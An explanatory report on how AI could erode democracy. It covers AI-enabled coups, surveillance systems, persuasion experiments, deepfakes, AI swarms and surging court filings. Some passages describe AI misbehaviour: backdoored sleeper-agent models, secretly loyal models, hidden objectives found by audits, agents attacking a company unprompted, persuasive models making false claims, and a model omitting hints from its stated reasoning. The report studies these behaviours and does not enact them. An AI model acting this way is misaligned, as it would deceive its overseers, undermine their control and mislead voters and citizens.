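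The evidence on oil supports the claim that weak democracies and autocracies are at risk much better than it supports the prediction that strong democracies will fail. It also can't show what would happen in the most extreme case, where rulers need almost no one's help to govern. Norway's oil didn't replace its teachers, judges or soldiers, and every oil state has needed people to run its offices and guard its rulers.

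### The fast version

AI could enable a ruler to seize power before it replaces most workers, because it might only need to replace the few thousand people whose refusal would stop a coup. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research group Forethought. They worry about coups by heads of state, military commanders and the leaders of AI companies.

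The simplest way for a ruler to need fewer people is to replace them with AI systems loyal to whoever is in charge. A president could present this as an ordinary reform, in which AI takes over logistics, then intelligence analysis, then drones and other weapons, always under the commander-in-chief. Each step might save money or lives. After enough of these steps, there might be nobody left in a position to refuse a president who ignored an election result.

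Davidson and colleagues propose that AI systems in government should obey the law and refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. A publicly known rule would be better than simple obedience, but it would be hard to apply in a crisis. Yoon claimed to be using a constitutional power, and his commanders had minutes to judge the order. An AI system that refused too readily would be dangerous too, since it might reject a lawful order in a war. Developers may also hesitate to build in such refusals after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for keeping restrictions on military use.

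Cotra also fears a second route, in which someone trains a model to be secretly loyal to one person before a government starts using it. If the model helped to build its successors, it could pass that loyalty on to them.

Nobody is known to have trained such a model, but a simpler version works in the laboratory. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't remove the behaviour.

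The proposed safeguard is to audit models for hidden loyalties and guard the training process against tampering. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a concealed goal. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which could use the model but couldn't examine its internals or training data, did not. An audit can therefore work, but only if the auditors get much deeper access than customers do, and the person they need to catch might be the developer's chief executive. Buying from several suppliers would help, since a plotter would then have to corrupt more than one.

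The third route is exclusive access to a system far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. Davidson and colleagues want developers to disclose what their systems can do and share access with several independent bodies, such as legislatures and courts. That seems safer than Cotra's idea of making companies sell every model they use, but a parliament given access may not have the staff to use it.

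The weakness of all these safeguards is that the people who would have to adopt them include those they are meant to restrain. The paper responds that leaders should act while nobody knows who would end up with the most power. A president who might be out of office in two years has some reason to limit what the next one can do. This is probably the best argument for acting early, though ambitious people often overestimate their own chances.

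How likely any of this is depends on whether AI would be loyal. In July hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. A ruler who used such systems as palace guards would be taking a considerable risk. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that even the strictest autocracy can't hold autonomous AI to account, because threats of punishment don't deter it. He overstates this, since an operator can change or switch off many systems without punishing them. But the claim that governments can't control AI conflicts with the claim that rulers could use it as a perfectly obedient army, unless the two apply at different times or to different systems. A plotter might also overestimate the system's loyalty and try anyway, which would be bad for everyone.

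### What surveillance systems already do

Surveillance is the area where AI has most reduced rulers' need for other people. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff, or one for every 180 people in the country, and well over 100,000 informers. A camera network that recognises faces can do part of that work with far fewer people.

There is some evidence that facial recognition helps governments suppress unrest. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues matched records of unrest across China with government contracts for facial recognition. Local authorities bought more of the technology after unrest, and places that bought more had less unrest later.

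*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems in countries ranging from the United States to China. It follows each system through ten stages, from the original idea to its current use, and looks for features that help concentrate force, weaken oversight or single out minorities. The evidence comes from public documents, audits, journalism and leaks.

| System | Use | What the sources report |
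|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras, United States | Tracking number plates for police, businesses and neighbourhoods | Police must log a reason for each search, but vague entries defeat the audits |
| Facial recognition vans, Britain | Finding suspects in public places | Operators have wide discretion under a patchwork of guidance |
| SlimmeCheck, Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | It wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
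| Lavender, Israel, used in Gaza | Identifying military targets | Analysts spent about 20 seconds on a check, though the army says they verify targets |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform, Xinjiang, China | Combining police, medical, phone and other data | It singles out Uyghurs for detention |
| Sfera, Moscow | Metro payments by facial recognition | Police had used it to detain 141 people over protests by 2022 |

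The researchers found the worrying features in both democracies and autocracies, in different combinations. They had expected the features to differ sharply between the two. The features also didn't require powerful AI. In Xinjiang, for example, advanced cameras feed a system that uses fairly simple rules to select people for the police to detain.

Six cases are too few to show that the type of government makes little difference. The researchers also chose systems that fitted an existing framework of AI-enabled authoritarianism, so they were likely to find authoritarian features. They did not study the features that restrain abuse, which they left for later work. Their sources were public and in English, which favours systems journalists had already investigated.

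Amsterdam tested SlimmeCheck with outside evaluators, published the results and scrapped the system, partly because it did worse than the existing method. Of their six cases, it is the only system that officials are known to have formally dismantled. Moscow, by contrast, introduced Sfera as a convenient way to pay for the metro, and police then used it to arrest past protesters before public holidays. Russian law exempts the security services from the limits on biometric data.

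The reports about Lavender may be the most troubling for the dependence argument, because they suggest that people can stop being a check on power well before anyone replaces them. Human analysts were still involved, and on paper they could have refused any target. But if they really spent 20 seconds on each, mostly to confirm that the target was male, they restrained very little.

Even with these systems, police in Moscow and Xinjiang have to make the arrests. Surveillance has so far reduced the need for informers much more than the need for officers, who can still refuse orders.

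### Reasons to doubt the argument

Citizens won the vote for several reasons, and rulers' economic need for them was only one. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 and Switzerland did so only in 1971, though both countries relied on women's work throughout. Black Americans worked, paid taxes and fought in two world wars before the Voting Rights Act of 1965 made their right to vote effective in much of the South. Organisation, protest and argument did much to bring about these changes.

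Pensioners are an even better counterexample to the dependence argument. Governments don't need them as workers or soldiers, yet they are among the best-protected groups in most rich democracies because they vote in large numbers. A defender of the argument can reply that pensioners are safe because workers love their parents and expect to grow old themselves, so a society without workers might treat pensioners differently. That may be true, but it's a guess about a kind of society nobody has seen, while the evidence that votes protect people the state doesn't need comes from existing societies.

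Voters can also pass legal protections while they still have the power to do so. In 1976, Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to put part of the state's oil revenue into a permanent fund, which has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut because the constitution protected the fund's capital but not the payments. A similar fund could hold shares in AI companies for every citizen. Alaska's experience suggests that the constitution should protect the payments too, though they would be safe only as long as someone enforced it.

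The owners of AI companies might support such protections out of self-interest. A ruler with an obedient army could take away their property as easily as anyone's right to vote, and rich people have often wanted independent courts to protect their property from rulers.

Replacing most workers may also take a long time or never happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. A war, a chip shortage or a political backlash could interrupt that improvement. Drago and Laine themselves expect slow progress in robotics to slow the transformation of physical work. Drones changed the war in Ukraine, but both armies still struggled to find enough soldiers. Farrell and Shalizi doubt that AI will ever produce a bureaucracy without people.

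Rulers' incentives could change before replacement is complete, but perhaps not as early as pessimists fear. In the worked example, the school programme keeps paying for itself until total wages fall below about 333, a little over half their starting level. A country could therefore lose many jobs before its finance ministry stopped wanting educated workers. The fast version doesn't require job losses on that scale, because soldiers, police and senior officials are a small part of any workforce, and a coup might require replacing only some of them.

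Finally, AI could make citizens stronger. Drago and Laine retell an example from *Anarchy as Architect* (2024) by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so bronze weapons favoured a small elite in chariots. Iron was common enough to arm armies of ordinary men, and power spread out again. AI resembles both metals in some ways. Anyone can copy an open-weights model, but running thousands of agents at once takes a data centre, and governments and large companies have most of those.

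Citizens may not need to match the state's computing power, though. South Korea's lawmakers had no army, but they could overturn martial law if they knew what was happening, reached the parliament building and voted before anyone stopped them. Cheap AI that helps people uncover abuses and organise quickly could be more useful to citizens than weapons. But a state that can read their messages and predict where they will gather can counter this, so a democracy's rules on surveillance may matter more than which side has the better model.

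## AI persuasion, fake participation and elections

Pensioners are well protected partly because they vote, which suggests that elections can protect people whom the state doesn't need. But this works only if voters can judge what politicians do and politicians can tell what voters want. AI could interfere in at least four ways, and each would damage a different part of democracy:

- It can persuade people in conversation. Elections let citizens weigh rival arguments, and they would do this worse if the side with the better AI usually won.
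- It can fabricate evidence, such as a video of a speech that a candidate never gave. Voters can't hold politicians to account if they punish them for things that didn't happen.
- It can simulate a crowd. Politicians can't represent the public if they mistake thousands of fake accounts for public opinion.
- It can make true evidence easier to deny. Journalists and courts expose wrongdoing less effectively if anyone caught on tape can call the tape a deepfake.

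Good experiments exist on persuasion, but they say nothing about deepfakes or fake crowds, where the evidence is thinner.

### What the persuasion experiments found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

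The same month, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues published *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* in Nature. They randomly assigned about 6,000 people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a real election. The AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the AI moved opposing voters by about 10 points. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, so it isn't clear that the results would carry over to a real campaign.

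*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the debaters, even though they chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Study | Sample | Comparison | Effect straight afterwards | What remained later |
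|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 people | No persuasive conversation | 9.4 points on average | 36–42% after a month, for one model |
| Lin and colleagues | About 6,000 people | AI for the rival candidate | About 1.5 to 4 points in the US, about 10 in Canada and Poland | About a third after more than a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 6,923 people, including a test on donations | A non-political chat | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
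| The same study | As above | Elite debaters | 4.6 points more than the debaters | 1.5 points more than all human persuaders |

The AI seems to win because it writes so much. Human debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted version. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

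Pushing a model to persuade can make it less accurate. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, 62% of the claims by one version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to argue with facts, compared with 78% when it used other strategies. The false claims may be a by-product of the model's persuasiveness rather than its cause, since telling another model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive.

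In the same experiments, giving models personal information about participants increased their persuasive effect by less than half a point on average, which lends little support to the popular fear that AI will tailor its arguments to each voter's weaknesses. Training had a larger effect. A small open-weights model became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o once the researchers added a second model to pick its most convincing replies. Rules that cover only the largest developers would therefore miss some highly persuasive models.

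AI can affect behaviour as well as opinions. In the 2026 study, people who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than a control group did, while those who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither type of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

### From changed opinions to changed votes

Suppose a campaign's AI talks to a share *r* of voters, and each conversation raises the chance of voting for its candidate by *e* percentage points. If a share *p* of the effect lasts until election day, and opposing campaigns cancel a share *o* of what is left, the candidate's share of the vote rises by

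*e* × *r* × *p* × (1 − *o*)

percentage points. The gap between two candidates changes by twice as much, because every voter who switches is also a loss for the other side.

| | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect straight after a conversation (*e*) | 4 points | 4 points | 10 points |
| Share of voters reached (*r*) | 1% | 8% | 25% |
| Share of the effect left on election day (*p*) | 15% | 33% | 100% |
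| Share that opponents cancel (*o*) | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Gain in vote share | 0.003 points | 0.05 points | 2 points |
| Change in the gap, with 5 million voters | 300 votes | About 5,300 votes | 200,000 votes |

The effects come from Lin and colleagues' results in the United States, Canada and Poland. The 33% persistence value is roughly what they found after a month, and the 15% value comes from the 2026 follow-up on policy opinions. Full persistence, 1% reach and both values of *o* are assumptions.

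The other values for reach are real figures used as stand-ins. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. About a quarter use chatbots daily for any purpose (Pew Research Center, 2026). Using these figures assumes that all these people met an AI pushing the same candidate. That overstates the reach of such an AI, because people who ask chatbots about politics mostly want facts, such as the date of the election.

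The table also relies on the assumption that a one-point shift in preference produces a one-point shift in votes. But someone whose support for a candidate rises from 10 to 14 out of 100 will still vote for the other candidate. People may change sides more easily on policy questions. In the 2026 study, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

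Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by 11,779 votes out of about 5 million. The middle case wouldn't have overturned that result, but the high case would decide almost any competitive election.

The high result is more than 600 times the low one. Reach accounts for a factor of 25, persistence for nearly 7, and the immediate effect, which the experiments measure best, for only 2.5. Good data on how many people discuss politics with AI, and how often, would therefore narrow this range more than another experiment showing that AI is persuasive.

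### Coordinated AI accounts

A campaign might not need to win arguments if it can make a view look popular. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Science, 2026) that groups of AI agents could create this impression on social media. Convincing fake accounts used to require staff, and Russia's Internet Research Agency employed hundreds of people. Automated accounts were cheaper, but they were often detectable because they posted the same text.

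One operator can run many fake accounts using software that coordinates AI agents, and a language model can give each account its own personality and adapt to how people respond. The accounts could join a community, learn how its members talk and gradually shift what seems normal there. UBC's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026) quotes a description of the result as "the illusion that everyone agrees". People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, so this illusion could influence them even if no single post persuaded anyone.

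The accounts could also harass people until they leave a discussion, or fill the web with text that future models learn from. Officials would also have trouble if the accounts sent them letters or comments on proposed rules.

Parts of AI-run fake participation clearly work. In an experiment made public in April 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts in a Reddit debating forum. The accounts, some posing as trauma survivors, posted more than a thousand comments over several months. The forum's members learned of the experiment only after the researchers told the moderators. The July intrusion at Hugging Face showed that hundreds of agents can coordinate, although they were attacking computers, not trying to influence people.

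Known operations have been much cruder. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterms* describes Doppelgänger, a Russian operation that used more than 50 fake accounts and over 1,000 bots to promote more than 150,000 posts. The analysis firm Graphika found that three groups of accounts linked to China got most of their attention from within their own circles.

These examples may make the threat look smaller than it is, because investigators catch clumsy operations more easily than skilled ones. Still, none of them matches what the Science article describes, so it is better to treat the article as a warning about what could happen.

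*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* proposes continuous detection and systems that record where content comes from. Stricter checks on who owns an account might work better against fake crowds, but they would make it easier for a government to identify its critics.

### Elections in 2024 and 2025

There was no sign that deceptive deepfakes decided the 2024 US presidential election, although many people had expected large numbers of them in that year's elections. The best-known American case was the cloned voice of President Biden in New Hampshire. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections that year and found no intent to deceive in half of them, for example when a candidate used AI to translate a speech. They argued that most of the deceptive content would have been cheap to make without AI.

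According to unnamed sources cited in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026), a classified American assessment found no evidence of successful foreign interference in the 2024 election. It did find influence campaigns, of which Russia's was the most significant. Intelligence agencies can usually determine who ran a campaign and whether anyone tampered with ballots, but not how many people the campaign persuaded.

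The most serious case was in Romania. In December 2024 its constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence documents described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had promoted Călin Georgescu, the surprise winner. The documents didn't show that AI ran the accounts or how many votes the accounts changed. The court may have been right, but cancelling an election on evidence like this does serious harm to democracy.

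In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with 63% of the vote. Her win is only weak evidence that such fakes are harmless, because a candidate with a smaller lead could have lost if a few thousand supporters had stayed at home.

### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns used AI openly in 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified nearly 300 AI-generated ads that year. Spending on them exceeded $187 million, up from about $50,000 in 2024. The true figures are probably higher. The project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that researchers find the ads through news reports, disclaimers and their own monitoring, which miss some.

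More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). Some ads were too absurd to deceive anyone, such as one that showed leading Democrats inside a Trojan horse. The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* describes others that are harder to dismiss. In one realistic video, James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas, seemed to read aloud posts he had actually written years earlier. In another, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia appeared to boast that he had seen a farm only on Instagram.

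Talarico won, and so did Abdul El-Sayed in Michigan, whom one ad showed laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". Their wins don't show that the ads had no effect, since an ad can sway some voters without changing the result. Strategists and other experts say the ads didn't sway voters, but none of them compared people who saw an ad with similar people who didn't.

The official evidence is also incomplete. Matishak (2026) reports in *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms* that in October two senior Democrats in Congress described a classified assessment that Russia was trying to harm their party. They said the assessment found no country trying to hack election systems. After the vote, CNA reported no sign that anyone had altered the count. But some operations may still come to light, and the government had cut its election protection teams in 2025.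 Researchers also depend on social media companies for data on who saw what. For now, there is no good evidence on how many votes AI swayed in the midterms.

Chatbots may also affect elections through ordinary mistakes. Bode and Groome report on an audit in which chatbots answered questions about when, where and how to vote accurately 92% to 95% of the time, and did worse in Spanish. Someone who goes to the wrong polling place because of a chatbot's mistake may lose their vote, even if persuasion would not have changed it.

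### True evidence that people can deny

In August 2024, Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at a Harris rally was made with AI. To make this claim, he needed only a public that knew deepfakes existed. Researchers call the benefit politicians get from such claims the "liar's dividend".

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians benefit from falsely dismissing a real scandal as misinformation, in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Among people who had read about the scandal, politicians who did this kept more support than those who said nothing. The excuse didn't work on people who had seen a video. The experiments took place before realistic fake video became common, so the excuse may work better now.

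AI fakes can also depict real events. After a Border Patrol agent killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, news media and at least one member of Congress circulated an AI-generated image of the shooting, according to Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool*. Anyone who wanted to cast doubt on the killing could then point to the fake image.

A chatbot may not be able to tell a voter whether an image or recording is real. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots in 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

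This may be the most lasting of the four problems, and election results are a poor way to detect it. In a poll cited by KPBS, 61% of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the election. Some concern is useful because it makes people check what they see, but too much could lead them to believe only the evidence that suits them.

### Reasons to think the fears are overstated

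In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and concluded that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choices in general elections is zero. Most voters already have a party, and they can see which candidate belongs to it. Lin and colleagues' results fit this, since they found much smaller effects in the United States than in Canada or Poland.

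Attention is also scarce. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study chatted for a median of 14 minutes because they were paid to take part. The researchers say that such conditions are hard to reproduce elsewhere, and that how many people see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is. Campaigns that want to mislead people can also edit a real video or hire an impersonator, as they could before AI.

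The main reply is that these experiments mostly measure the effect of one conversation, while many people now talk to chatbots often. Pew Research Center found that 12% of Americans use them several times a day and another 4% almost constantly. Campaigns have also begun using AI to hold text conversations with voters, according to reports cited in the 2026 study.

Repeated conversations could shift opinions much more than a single one. Suppose each conversation moves someone 4 points on a 100-point scale, and a third of that effect remains after a month. If the effects simply add up, a person who has one conversation a month will eventually be about 6 points above their starting position right after each conversation. With weekly conversations the total would be about 17 points, and with daily ones more than 100, which is impossible. Later conversations must therefore add less at some point,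 but nobody knows when. It might be after the second conversation, once the person has heard the best arguments.

People's everyday chatbots also aren't campaign tools, and most conversations with them have nothing to do with politics. But if a popular chatbot favoured one side, the other side might not notice and couldn't reply inside the conversation, so *o* in the formula would be close to zero.

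A chatbot can favour certain political parties without anyone intending it. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority tested four chatbots as voting advisers and found that one of the same two parties came first in more than half of cases. It warned voters not to rely on them. Other election authorities could run similar tests cheaply before each vote, though such tests can't show what chatbots tell people over months of private conversation.

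## Courts, agencies and legislatures under AI-driven demand

Between elections, citizens influence the state mostly through procedures such as lawsuits, appeals, comments on proposed rules, requests for documents and petitions. Many of these are free or cheap, and the number of submissions has stayed manageable largely because preparing them takes work. Generative AI can now do much of that work in seconds.

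### Effort as a filter

Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, model the choice to go to court without a lawyer. Someone has a claim worth *v*, a probability *π* of winning it and a drafting cost *d*, which is mostly time. If AI removes a share *a* of that cost, filing is worthwhile when

*πv* ≥ (1 − *a*)*d*

A claim with a 10% chance of winning $5,000 is worth $500 on average. If drafting it takes 30 hours and the claimant values an hour at $20, the drafting costs $600 and they don't file. If AI does 90% of the drafting, the cost falls to $60 and they file. Someone with only a 2% chance of winning $5,000, worth $100 on average, now files too.

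The old cost also kept out good claims. Someone with a 90% chance of winning $600 would not have filed either, because the claim was worth only $540, less than the cost of bringing it. Effort is also a bigger obstacle for some people than for others. The economists Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li found that after American social security offices closed, the number of people receiving disability benefits in the surrounding areas fell by 16%. The effect was largest among people with moderately severe conditions and little education, whom a fair filter would be unlikely to remove.

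### A tenfold queue

Suppose an agency receives 100 complaints a month, 40 of them justified, and its staff can decide 110. AI then raises the number of complaints to 1,000 a month, 80 of them justified, and the agency hires no more staff.

If the staff take complaints in order, the backlog grows by 890 a month. After a year, 10,680 people are waiting, and a new complaint will take about eight years to reach the front of the queue. The staff could instead skim all the complaints first and decide only those that look justified. The table is based on the assumption that they make no mistakes when skimming.

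| Situation | Full decisions a month | Justified complaints decided |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 40 |
| After AI, in order of arrival | 110 | About 9 |
| After AI, skimming takes 10% of the time of a full decision | 10 | At most 10 |
| After AI, skimming takes 5% of the time of a full decision | 60 | At most 60 |

The agency helps more people than before if recognising a weak complaint takes less than 7% of the time that a full decision takes. If recognition takes much longer than that, the agency helps far fewer. AI may slow recognition, because a clumsy letter used to be a rough sign of a weak case, and letters written with a chatbot look competent even when the case is weak.

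### Courts and tribunals

The measured increases in court cases are all well below tenfold. The best figures come from American federal courts. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) counted civil cases with at least one self-represented party, excluding prisoners' cases. These made up about 11% of civil cases for nearly two decades and 16.8% in fiscal 2025. Their number rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. Nearly all the growth came from self-represented plaintiffs, mostly in fields such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened.

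Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints. It flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. It wrongly flagged only one of 800 complaints from before capable chatbots existed.

They don't claim to have proved that AI caused the rise, since everyone got access to chatbots at about the same time. Zhang and colleagues come closer to proving it by using prisoners, who rarely have internet access, as a comparison group. Across 89 federal districts, self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points more among other litigants than among prisoners, or by 5.7 points after adjusting for an earlier trend. The researchers work for a company that produces tests of legal AI, but court records are public, so others can repeat the calculation.

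The courts have kept up with the extra cases so far. Shah and Levy found that about the same share of self-represented cases ended within 180 days as before the pandemic. But by mid-2025 these cases were producing 158% more docket entries (such as motions, responses and orders) per court in their first 180 days, so judges and clerks appear to be doing more work in the same time. ArentFox Schiff's *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts* reports that Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota, considers the threat "existential". The figures on how long cases take don't yet support that prediction.

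It's less clear that the new litigants are better off. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that courts dismissed 61.1% of complaints that seemed to be AI-written and 53.6% of the others. The AI-flagged complaints won no more often, even though they contained more legal citations. AI may not have made these complaints worse, since people with weak cases may be more likely to use it. More of the flagged complaints came from apparent first-time filers, which suggests that AI is bringing in new people as well as helping habitual litigants sue more often.

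Australia's Fair Work Commission, which handles disputes over dismissal and pay, is under more obvious strain. The Commission's *General Manager statement* (2026) reports that it received 44,039 applications in the ten months to April 2026, only 36 fewer than in the whole of the previous year, when applications reached a record. The Commission expected its workload to have grown by over 70% in three years. QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission President reveals ‘perfect storm’ as AI, funding cuts hit* (2026) reports that it must also cut its budget by about 11%. If its budget had otherwise stayed level, it would have roughly half as much money per unit of work as three years earlier.

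The Fair Work Commission's president, Justice Adam Hatcher, told barristers that "the only reasonable inference" was that AI was the main cause of the rise in claims, according to iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*. In the commission's own preliminary research, 40% of the applicants surveyed said they had used AI (Shannon and Rothfield, *Drowning in dismissal claims*, 2026). That figure doesn't show how many of them would not have filed without it. The commission lists other pressures, including several major cases about pay and about 1,400 extra rulings that a court decision forced it to make.

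### Information requests and public comments

The Scottish Information Commissioner (2026), who hears appeals from people unhappy with how a public body handled their information request, reports that appeals rose from 593 to 1,084 in a year. In one two-month period, two applicants sent 120 appeals that were apparently written entirely by AI. Without those 120, appeals would still have risen by 63%, and the figures don't show how much of that was due to AI. Under a new policy, the commissioner can hold back extra cases from very heavy users until others are resolved. This rations the office's time by person rather than by how much effort applicants put in, which seems fairer, but it works only if one person can't file under many names.

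Comments on proposed rules create a different problem, because officials may treat their number as a measure of public opinion. In June 2025, Southern California's air quality agency voted 7 to 5 to reject fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the fees through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-written advocacy letters. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a republished Los Angeles Times report, says that agency staff asked a small sample of the supposed senders whether they had sent the comments. Five replied, and three said they knew nothing about them.

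Despite the headline, nobody has established that the comments changed the vote. Other factors may have influenced it: a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances, about 250 people took part in the meeting, and many opponents had real worries about cost. AI's role in the campaign is also unclear, and three people out of five is too small a sample to estimate how many comments were false.

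Fake comments are also older than ChatGPT. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments the Federal Communications Commission received about internet rules in 2017 were fake, and that a single college student had sent 7.7 million. Software can't catch AI-written comments by looking for repeated text, so an agency has to check who sent each one. American agencies can't safely ignore the comments, because they must respond to significant objections or risk having a court strike down the rule.

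Legislators have trouble telling the difference too. In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 American state legislators, some written by students and some by GPT-3. The response rate for GPT-3's emails was less than two percentage points lower than for the students' emails. GPT-3 was far weaker than any current model.

### Ballot initiatives

In some countries and American states, citizens can put a proposed law to a public vote by collecting enough signatures. A Swiss federal initiative needs 100,000 signatures within 18 months. The requirement is supposed to show that a proposal has real support before it goes to a vote.

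The political scientist David Altman argues that these votes can work as "safety valves" that let citizens act when politicians won't. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, Altman (2026) warns that AI could make such votes cheaper and more frequent by drafting the law, finding sympathetic voters and organising the volunteers who collect signatures. He imagines a European country in 2029 where opaque backers use AI to stir up anger over immigration, draft a mass deportation law and gather the signatures in days. Fake personas then flood the debate, and the law passes with 58% of the vote.

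In his account, the procedure works as designed, but citizens lose the slow stages in which groups used to form, argue and revise a proposal. He would rather have AI support deliberation, and proposes watermarks on AI content, public-interest AI platforms and independent audits of algorithms.

His scenario is an illustration, not evidence that this is happening, and some of his real examples are weak. He says the 2016 Brexit vote had "similar dynamics" to recent AI interference, but it took place six years before ChatGPT was released. Signatures are also harder to automate than comments, because officials check them against the electoral roll and most places still require a person to sign on paper. These checks can fail even without AI: in 2024 it emerged that Swiss prosecutors were investigating suspected forgeries by paid signature collectors. AI's main effect on initiatives may be to help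 campaigns find real people who will sign, which is legal and difficult to object to. Introducing online signing would further weaken the signature requirement as a filter on initiatives.

### When agencies automate their answers

An agency that receives more than its staff can read will be tempted to automate its decisions. Australia tried this on a large scale with Robodebt, a welfare scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not AI, but it shows how automating a first decision can affect the reasons given for it, who is responsible for it and how people appeal against it.

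The scheme spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months unemployed would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing and properly claimed benefits. The government would then demand some of those benefits back. It claimed A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people in this way.

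The letters didn't properly explain the averaging, so people couldn't see what was wrong. They had to disprove the debt themselves, often with payslips from years earlier, which many no longer had. In most cases no official had examined the person's circumstances and decided they owed the money. It took a royal commission to work out who was responsible. In 2024 Australia's public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct.

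People could appeal, and some won. From March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The department neither challenged these rulings nor changed the scheme, and because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, other people with the same problem didn't hear of them. Each successful appeal corrected the error for one person, but the system kept repeating it thousands of times a week. The government didn't concede Carney's point until November 2019, in a Federal Court case.

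A language model could write every claimant a clear letter, but the reasons it gives might not be the real reasons for the decision. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic added hints about the answers to test questions. When its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time. Newer models may do better. A court reviewing an agency's decision needs to know why the agency made it, which a plausible explanation written afterwards doesn't show.

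The incentives given to companies that use AI can be a bigger problem than the technology. In *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier on Security), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders describe an American programme that pays companies to use AI to review requests for certain treatments under Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. The companies earn more when they prevent spending that counts as wasteful. A human clinician must review refusals, but the company still gains if a patient with a good case doesn't appeal because it is too much trouble.

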